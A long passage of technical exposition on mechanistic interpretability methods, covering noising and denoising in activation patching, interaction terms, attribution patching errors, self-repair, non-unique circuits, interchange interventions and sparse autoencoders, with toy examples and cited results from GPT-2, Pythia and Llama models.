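Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Let Y(r, m) be the score when the component has its activation from prompt m and the rest of the model runs on prompt r. With a for the clean prompt and a′ for the corrupted one,

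noising effect = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)

denoising effect = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′).

Both effects are exact measurements, but they depend on the prompts. Patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre finds components that respond to the landmark, but not those that detect English or predict a place name, because these behave the same way on both prompts. Patching between the clean prompt and an Italian version of it would find components that track the language. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that researchers use many variants of the method and have little agreement on how to choose among them.

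A sufficient component can also depend on earlier ones. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes the result of the earlier step. Noising the head, the neuron or either word embedding disrupts the answer.

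### Two copies of one input

A toy network shows how treating these effects as contributions goes wrong. The network takes an input x, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and stores two copies of it, A and B. It combines the copies using one of the three rules below, each of which outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

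| Output | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of A and B | ½ | ½ | 0 |

With OR, noising A has no effect because B is still intact, while denoising A fully restores the output. With AND, noising A destroys the output, but denoising A has no effect while B is still corrupted. The scores for B are the same by symmetry. The noising scores add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, although noising both components changes the output by 1 in each case. The scores add up correctly only for the average, the only one of the three rules that an additive surrogate can express.

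Real studies combine single scores in this way. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scored each of more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B by ablating (disabling) it on its own, then combined the top 200 components into a circuit for some comparisons. Sun calls this method naive but says it works quite well in practice. It would find no components to include in a circuit for the OR network.

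### The interaction inside a noising score

In causal inference, the indirect effect of an input is the part that reaches the output through a given component, and the direct effect is the part that goes around it. Some interpretability papers use these terms differently. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), for example, a component's direct effect is what it adds straight to the output, and its indirect effect is its influence through later layers.

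Researchers who noise a component have usually assumed that they are isolating the indirect effect through it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they are measuring a sum:

noising effect = pure indirect effect + INT.

The pure indirect effect is what denoising measures, so the interaction INT is the gap between the two experiments:

INT = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′) − Y(a′, a) + Y(a′, a′).

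A positive INT means the component raises the score more when the rest of the model is in its clean state. The total difference between the clean and corrupted runs is the pure indirect effect plus the pure direct effect Y(a, a′) − Y(a′, a′) plus INT. For OR this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and for AND it gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

Interactions are likely in a transformer because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream, which sums the outputs of earlier components. Patching a head changes only what that head adds to the sum, and the rest of the stream at that point still comes from the original prompt. Suppose the head and the rest of the stream each supply 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the later layers square the total. The output is 4 with both clean, 1 with one clean and 0 with neither. Noising the head lowers the output by 4 − 1 = 3, denoising it raises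 the output by 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is the difference, 2.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a general formula,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B is the same difference for the rest of the stream, and H̄ contains the second derivatives of the later computation, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the squaring example, both differences are 1 and the second derivative is 2. It follows that

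|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖H‖.

The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and it is zero when the later layers act as a linear function (plus a constant) over that region.

### How far the rankings diverge

If interactions were negligible, noising and denoising would rank a model's heads in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings on several standard tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on the Greater-Than task, where the model completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17".

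The choice of corrupted prompt mattered even within one task. Indirect object identification (IOI) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, the correlation was 0.919. When it used three new names, so that none was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509. The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 Medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

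Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr has compiled from known code, so that they can check the results against the right answer. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs in one benchmark, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component's effect usually adds to the effect of everything else. A method that assumes separate effects can therefore do well on most of this benchmark and still fail on a trained language model.

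### Name movers and the heads that feed them

Wang and colleagues (2023) identified 26 heads in GPT-2 Small as the IOI circuit and assigned roles to most of them. Name movers copy the right name to the output, and backup name movers take over when the name movers are disabled. Other heads detect that a name is repeated and pass on its position. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Negative name movers push towards the wrong answer.

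Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of the model on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt had three new names. The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
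| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction (detects repetition) | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but the interaction cancels almost nine-tenths of it in the noising score. For L9H6, the interaction more than cancels the denoising effect. The head ranks second by denoising but third from last by noising, because removing its clean activation improves the answer. Someone who relied on noising alone would classify L9H6, one of the three main name movers, as harmful.

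Denoising makes the opposite mistake. L8H6 and L5H5 matter only because of what other heads do with their output, and in a corrupted run those other heads have no repeated name to work with. Nine heads detect repetition or pass on its position. Noising ranks all of them in the top 26, but denoising ranks only L5H5 that high. The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average.

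### Groups of components

Researchers rarely stop at single components. They disable a whole group, or everything outside a proposed circuit, and expect the single scores to say roughly what will happen. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show what the single scores leave out. For two components,

effect of noising both = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction.

A larger group has one such extra term for every subset of two or more components, so a group of 26 heads has about 67 million.

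Cross-interactions have the opposite sign from INT in the toy network. With OR, noising both copies lowers the output by 1 and noising either one alone doesn't change it, so the cross-interaction is +1. With AND, noising both copies lowers the output by 1, but so does noising either one alone, so the cross-interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

Effects can fail to add even in a linear network, if one component reads another's output. Suppose an early component writes 1 and a later one reads that value and writes −0.3 times it, so the output is 0.7. Noising the early component lowers the output by 0.7, because the later one changes with it. Noising the later component raises the output by 0.3. The separate effects sum to a drop of 0.4, but noising both components lowers the output by 0.7. Noising and denoising agree for each component here, so INT is zero for both even though their effects don't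 add. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda makes the related point that linear estimates add up for heads in the same layer but not for heads in different layers.

Measurements on the IOI circuit show how large these terms can be. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added, ablating all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but the measured drop was only 3.68. The drop was smaller than for the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. On average, the other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

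Adding up separate effects can also underestimate the combined effect. In the Greater-Than task, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time underestimates the pair's importance.

### Attribution patching

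Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and prompt pair. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters can have 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a shortcut. It estimates the noising effect as

(M(a) − M(a′)) · ∇Y,

where M(a) and M(a′) are the component's clean and corrupted activations and ∇Y is the gradient of the score with respect to that activation in the clean run. Taking the gradient in the corrupted run instead gives an estimate of the denoising effect. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimates for every component at once. For all heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times.

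The shortcut assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other. This assumption is separate from additivity, and either can fail without the other. In the toy network, with OR written as A + B − AB, the gradient with respect to A in the clean run is 1 − B = 0. Attribution patching therefore reproduces the noising score of 0 exactly, which is still misleading if taken as A's contribution. In the squaring example, the slope is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so attribution patching estimates effects of 4 and 0, while the true effects are 3 and 1.

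Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. If a head scores one word at 6 and its only competitor at 0, the first word gets 99.8% of the attention, and small changes in its score barely affect that weight. A patch that lowers the score to −2 reduces the weight by 0.88, but the linear estimate of the reduction is only 0.02. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

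The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component directly adds 10 to the output but subtracts 9 through its influence on later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the approximation estimates the indirect effect as −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the estimate with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time and averaging the absolute values of the results.

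Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error on the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The error was 7% of the range of true effects for Gemma 2 2B on Greater-Than, 18% for GPT-2 on IOI and 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

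Most of the error comes from curvature in the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang estimate this curvature with one extra backward pass, which gives them a correction and a warning score for unreliable estimates. The correction usually helps but can overshoot when the patch is large. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting it into five smaller steps lowered it to 18%.

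Exact patches on a few components can also correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. By learning typical errors from a small set of prompts, they reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. They add that accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee that a circuit will work when its parts are patched together. These repairs address the straight-line assumption but not the additive one. Nanda recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses for stricter testing, and that still seems the right use for it.

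### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often compensate for part of its missing contribution. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the McGrath team's finding that later components restored about 70% of what the ablated component had contributed, so an ablation score would reflect only the remaining 30% or so.

In the IOI circuit the compensation is stronger. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three name movers changed the score by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects.

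They also prove that some backups are impossible to find from single measurements on the intact model. In the OR network, with A as the main component, B has a noising effect of 0 and a gradient of 0. An irrelevant component has the same two values, so B can be distinguished from it only by ablating A first. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much its effect grows after they remove the name movers. On average, this ranked a known backup above 94% of the other heads, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The user must supply the main components, and the method does badly if they are wrong. When the name movers were replaced with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average was 40%, worse than chance.

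*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation for a failed component comes from a counterweight, a later component that opposes the main one all the time, and not from anything that switches on after the failure. In the linear example above, the early component writes 1, but removing it reduces the total by only 0.7 because the opposing −0.3 also disappears. An observer might think that the later component had switched on to compensate.

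To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength of the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. The task was to judge statements true or false, and in each of four models one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They moved these neurons in steps between their activation on a true statement and on its false counterpart. A component that switches on only when the main signal is lost should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 instead changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights.

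This is good evidence for counterweights on that task, but it covers a single judgement read from a single token. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both a release and a growing response in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads, one at a time. As they did, opposition from other heads faded almost to zero, while the response of backup heads increased. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backup response. Both mechanisms may therefore exist, and a single ablation can't distinguish them because it measures the model only before and after the whole removal, not at the steps between.

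### Activations that no input produces

Ablation often sets an activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Neither value has to occur on any real input, so Kramár and colleagues exclude both from their definition of a component's effect. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 4 on a false one. Swapping the true activation for the false one changes it by 1, while setting it to zero changes it by 5. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where 1 is the original activation and −1 is a full swap, zero activation corresponds to −9. The experimenter did not choose this value, and it differs between pairs of statements.

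Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between prompts partly because it tends to disturb the model less. Each activation then comes from a real input, but the combination may still be one that no real input produces. In the toy network, A and B are copies of the same input, so they always agree, and OR and AND give the same output on every real input. A patched run with A = 0 and B = 1 puts the network in a state that it never reaches without patching. The patch reveals a real difference in how the two networks are built, but that difference would affect their output only if A and B disagreed. SHAP has a similar weakness when it mixes features from different examples.

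The choice of replacement may also explain why two studies disagree about the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, the heads they had recovered became more important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' activations with ones from corrupted prompts, three of the eight backups hardly responded (their effects changed by at most 0.02), although Wang and colleagues had described these three as behaving like name movers. The two studies also scored the heads differently, so the replacement may not be the whole reason.

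### Reporting the interaction

One response to these problems is to use denoising, which measures a component's effect while the rest of the model is in its corrupted state. This is called the "pure" effect, but the name is misleading because the corrupted state is as much a context as the clean state. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" would swap the denoising and noising effects, apart from their signs. Neither effect is the component's own contribution unless the two agree.

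Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose reporting the interaction as a diagnostic, and reject removing it. They draw a comparison with epidemiology, where an interaction is often a finding in itself. In one study, drinking alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so an average effect would have described neither group. Likewise, a large interaction for a head is a sign that its score depends on the state of the rest of the model, and that a ranking of single scores may miss something.

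This advice is sound, and following it for single components takes little compute. Measuring both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144. Testing every pair of heads would take another 10,296 runs, and testing every group of three another 487,344.

Interpreting the number is harder. Negative name movers and heads that detect repetition both have positive interactions with the S-inhibition heads, but disabling an S-inhibition head makes the negative name movers less harmful and the repetition detectors less useful. The three backups that did not respond to the loss of the name movers all have negative interactions, as one would expect of real substitutes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could recognise these cases because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles by disabling groups of heads, and they say that the new measure can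 guide such a search but not replace it.

An interaction can also be small because the corrupted prompts differ from the originals in only a few ways. When the corrupted IOI prompts only swapped the names, the interactions almost disappeared, and so did the evidence for some of the circuit. With those prompts, noising ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26, although one of them, L5H5, had ranked second when the corrupted prompts used three new names.

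## Circuits and high-level algorithms as surrogates

A circuit is a subgraph of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Unlike a list of separate patching effects, a circuit is a surrogate that researchers can run, by ablating everything outside it and comparing the output with the full network's. Causal abstraction uses a different surrogate, a short algorithm whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Both surrogates have to predict what the network does, often under interventions, which is a stricter test than a probe faces. But very different circuits and algorithms can pass the same tests on the same network.

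### Running a subgraph on its own

In a transformer, the nodes of the graph are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge means that a later component reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe how a common search method called ACDC finds a circuit. It starts with the full graph and tries removing edges one at a time. It drops an edge e from the current circuit C if

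KL(p_M ‖ p_C∖e) < τ,

where p_M and p_C∖e are the output probabilities of the full network and of the circuit without e. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, so a higher threshold τ gives a smaller and less accurate circuit. A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies attribution patching to edges and keeps those with the largest estimated effects.

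Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three standards. Let F(M) be the network's average score on the task and F(C) the circuit's. The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if, for every set K of its components, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K), so that removing the same components has a similar effect on the circuit and the network. A circuit that omits a backup component fails this test, because removing the main component ruins the circuit's score but not the network's. The IOI circuit's heads form too many sets to test them all, so researchers check completeness on a sample. The circuit is minimal if every component affects the score, at least after some others are removed. Later papers often measure minimality as the share of edges kept.

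The components outside the circuit still need some value, and that value is part of the surrogate. For example, the network from the previous section outputs A OR B, where A and B both copy the input X. We assume X is 1 half the time. The circuit {A} behaves differently depending on what replaces B.

| Value of B | Output of the circuit {A} | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | X | 0 |
| Always 1 | Always 1 | ½ |
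| Its average, ½ | 1 if X = 1, ½ if X = 0 | ¼ |
| Its value on another random input | 1 if X = 1, a coin flip if X = 0 | ¼ |

So {A} is perfectly faithful only when B is set to 0. For A AND B, it would be perfectly faithful only with B set to 1.

Trained networks are just as sensitive. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for choosing between "is" and "are". When they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, the circuits kept 90% to 94% of the network's accuracy on average. When they used zeros instead, the same circuits did no better than guessing. Results also depend on whether the test keeps only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of any component that has a selected edge. On a copying task, the second rule raised the accuracy of one set of edges in Pythia-1.4b by 85 percentage points.

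### Three faithful circuits in one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the A OR B network to prove that a search for a faithful circuit can have several correct answers. X is 1 with probability p. The candidate circuits are the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and every node outside the chosen circuit is set to 0. The risk is the average probability of a wrong output.

On ordinary inputs, the circuit {A} outputs A and the circuit {B} outputs B, both of which equal X. The circuit {A, B} is the whole network. All three have zero risk, while the empty circuit always outputs 0 and has risk p. The task is therefore not identifiable.

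A preference for small circuits eliminates {A, B}, the only candidate that contains both routes, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Any other rule that doesn't depend on the names A and B must also score these two circuits equally, because swapping the names turns one circuit into the other and leaves the network unchanged.

Interventions on single nodes resolve the problem. If a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. This intervention doesn't affect the circuit {B}, because A lies outside it, so {B} still predicts X and is wrong whenever X is 0. If this query has weight w, the risk of {B} is at least w(1 − p), which is above zero. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when B is set to 1. Only {A, B} is correct on every query. With p = ½ and equal weight on the ordinary query and the four interventions that set A or B to 0 or 1, the risks are 0.2 for {A} and {B}, 0.7 for the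 empty circuit and 0 for {A, B}.

The circuit {A} also fails the completeness standard. Removing A makes the circuit output 0, while the network still outputs X through B. The circuit {A, B} is complete, and it even passes Wang and colleagues' version of minimality, since A matters once B is removed.

In this example, the interventions to add are obvious. In a large network, a redundant route may be active only in some contexts, and finding interventions that expose it is an open problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations until someone finds such interventions. In this example, that means reporting that either route suffices.

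### Counting explanations in small networks

Ties can be numerous even in a small trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of its subgraphs, 85 computed the function perfectly on their own. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. These 85 circuits had an average of about 536 ways to assign a gate to every neuron, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

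As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A perfect circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra edge count as two. Méloux and colleagues also removed everything outside a circuit, which is like setting it to zero, and setting it to zero is what made {A} look perfect above. Stricter queries would eliminate some candidates, but there is no reason to expect only one to remain.

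### Repeating the search in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the circuits it finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP and its variants on GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. When they resampled the prompts at random, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at that level of overlap. With freshly generated prompts or paraphrases, the average was about 0.8.

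Some of this variation comes from the network. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. With this much variation, changing a few prompts can move an edge across the cut-off for inclusion.

The method's settings mattered even more. On the Greater-Than task, two settings of one method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the same Llama model, with only 3 edges in common. Yet the circuits disagreed with the model on almost the same share of prompts, 20% and 19%. The IOI results are weak evidence about the stability of faithful circuits, because every IOI circuit found in that model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts.

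Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They caution that instability does not prove a tie, since more data or better estimates might remove some of it.

### Different circuits, similar behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether a network uses two mechanisms when two searches return different circuits. Each prompt contained five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model had to output the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. With three repeats per condition in each of five Pythia models, they extracted 75 circuits.

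In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the graphs might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

Testing the circuits on each other's prompts suggested otherwise. The researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition those edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, so the extra edges helped with copying in general.

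These tests can detect a real difference. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

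The 75 copying circuits also differ from the two routes in the A OR B network. Removing any one of the circuits cut the model's accuracy to below 0.5%, whereas B takes over completely when A is removed. This suggests that the circuits are variants built around a shared core. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. "One mechanism" is a fair description of these results, although tests on edges could miss differences in the information the edges carry.

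### Interchange interventions

A circuit shows where a computation happens and leaves open what it computes. In causal abstraction, a researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for activations that play the role of its variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and the hypothesis is that it computes S = a + b and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs:

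1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 1 and save the activations that supposedly hold S.
2. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S becomes 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. In surrogate terms, IIA is one minus the risk, where each swap is a query and each disagreement is an error.

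The swap can distinguish between algorithms that give the same sum when nobody intervenes. In the test above, the network should output 1 + 6 = 7 if the activations hold b + c instead. Setting A to 1 in the A OR B network is also an interchange intervention, since A takes the value 1 when X is 1.

A perfect score still doesn't rule out competing algorithms. In the small network with 85 perfect circuits, Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

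### Alignment maps that do the work

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often look for new coordinates in which to make the swap. An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations into these coordinates. Researchers swap the values of some coordinates between the two inputs, then use the inverse map φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns φ by gradient descent. It normally restricts φ to rotations, on the assumption that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace.

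Without such a restriction, almost any network matches any algorithm, according to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues mentioned in the section on probes. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network solves the task. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

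Roughly, the match is possible because each input produces distinct activations, so a flexible φ can identify the input and write each variable's value into separate coordinates. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the result into an output.

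Experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues tested an IOI algorithm that records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Pythia-410M began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but their most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. A linear match therefore looks like better evidence, an intuition the researchers share but say they can't justify formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the answer themselves.

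The flexible maps passed an ordinary test on held-out sentences but did badly on sentences with names that never appeared in training. Holding out whole categories, such as names, is therefore a more demanding test than holding out random examples. It helps expose memorisation but does not settle how flexible a map should be.

### A direction that opens an unused route

Even a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study patches that replace only the part of an activation vector along a direction v of length 1:

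h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v,

where h_A and h_B are the activations on prompts A and B.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and its activation vector is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. No later component uses the first activation, and the second controls the output. Replacing the whole vector from one prompt with the vector from the other does not affect the output, because the second activation stays at 0.

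Suppose we now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference v·h_A − v·h_B is √2, so the patched vector is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output changes because the patch uses the difference between the prompts in the first activation to move the second, which affects the output, from 0 to 1. The network never connects the two activations on these prompts, so the result wrongly suggests that the patch transferred a variable the network uses.

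MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the position of the names in IOI, although that MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that held up in further tests, so the method can succeed. The same algebra may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't store, since the edit can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

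Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that a direction remains useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model. Makelov and colleagues give an equivalent description in which the effect is real. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, sets the second activation to −1, so one could say that two directions carry the variable and normally cancel. They doubt this reading because it would imply that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair.

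Both sides can be right because they are defending different claims. The direction lets a researcher control the output, but that control is poor evidence that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs. Patching the whole layer is a simple way to check whether it does. Rejecting every patch that creates an unnatural state would be too strict, because the interventions that singled out {A, B} also create such states.

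### Inputs outside the prompt set

Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the network on all 225 test prompts, the number Bayat Makou and colleagues used in each condition. We can then be 95% confident that the circuit disagrees with the network on less than about 1.3% of prompts drawn in the same way, but the test puts no limit on how often they disagree on other prompts.

Searching for a small circuit can make this gap worse. Suppose B in the A OR B network also switches on when a rare phrase appears. If none of the test prompts contains the phrase, {A} can look perfectly faithful, and the search may discard B as redundant. When the phrase appears and X is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit outputs 0. Even {A, B} makes this mistake if its only edge into B is the one from X. The search may omit the edge from the phrase to B because it has no effect on the test prompts.

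The IOI circuit has failed outside its original prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which it failed systematically on some harmless inputs. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different sentence templates for the same task lead to different circuits. Researchers can add such templates to the prompt set once they know about them, but they could not have identified which ones to add from a high faithfulness score on the old prompts.

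## Sparse dictionaries and the sum of a few directions

Circuit discovery usually takes the network's own parts, such as attention heads and MLPs, as its units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find better units. They approximate each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The training loss measures how closely the sum matches the activation, but not whether the model uses those directions. Very different sets of directions can match equally well.

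### Encoder, decoder and penalty

For an activation h, the encoder computes a strength for each of s latents,

z = g(Wh + b),

and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + … + z_s d_s.

Here g is a simple rule that sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average, over a large body of text, of

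‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_s).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.

The dictionary usually has many more latents than an activation has numbers. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where an activation has 4,096 numbers. Their dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents, of which 64, 128 or 256 were active on a typical token.

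These formulas contain four assumptions about concepts. A concept is a direction, because each term in the sum is a fixed vector times a number. Concepts add, so the direction for anger contributes the same vector to an angry letter as to an angry poem. Only a few concepts are active at once, and the strength of each is a single non-negative number.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how models respond to the strength and sum of steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. One direction steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how much of it Hewitt added. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered a model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt had trained the vectors to do this, so one could object that the model never uses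 such directions by itself. Hewitt replies that directions from SAEs are no more natural. The experiments prove that a model can respond this way, but they don't show how often it does so on ordinary text, which is what researchers fit SAEs to.

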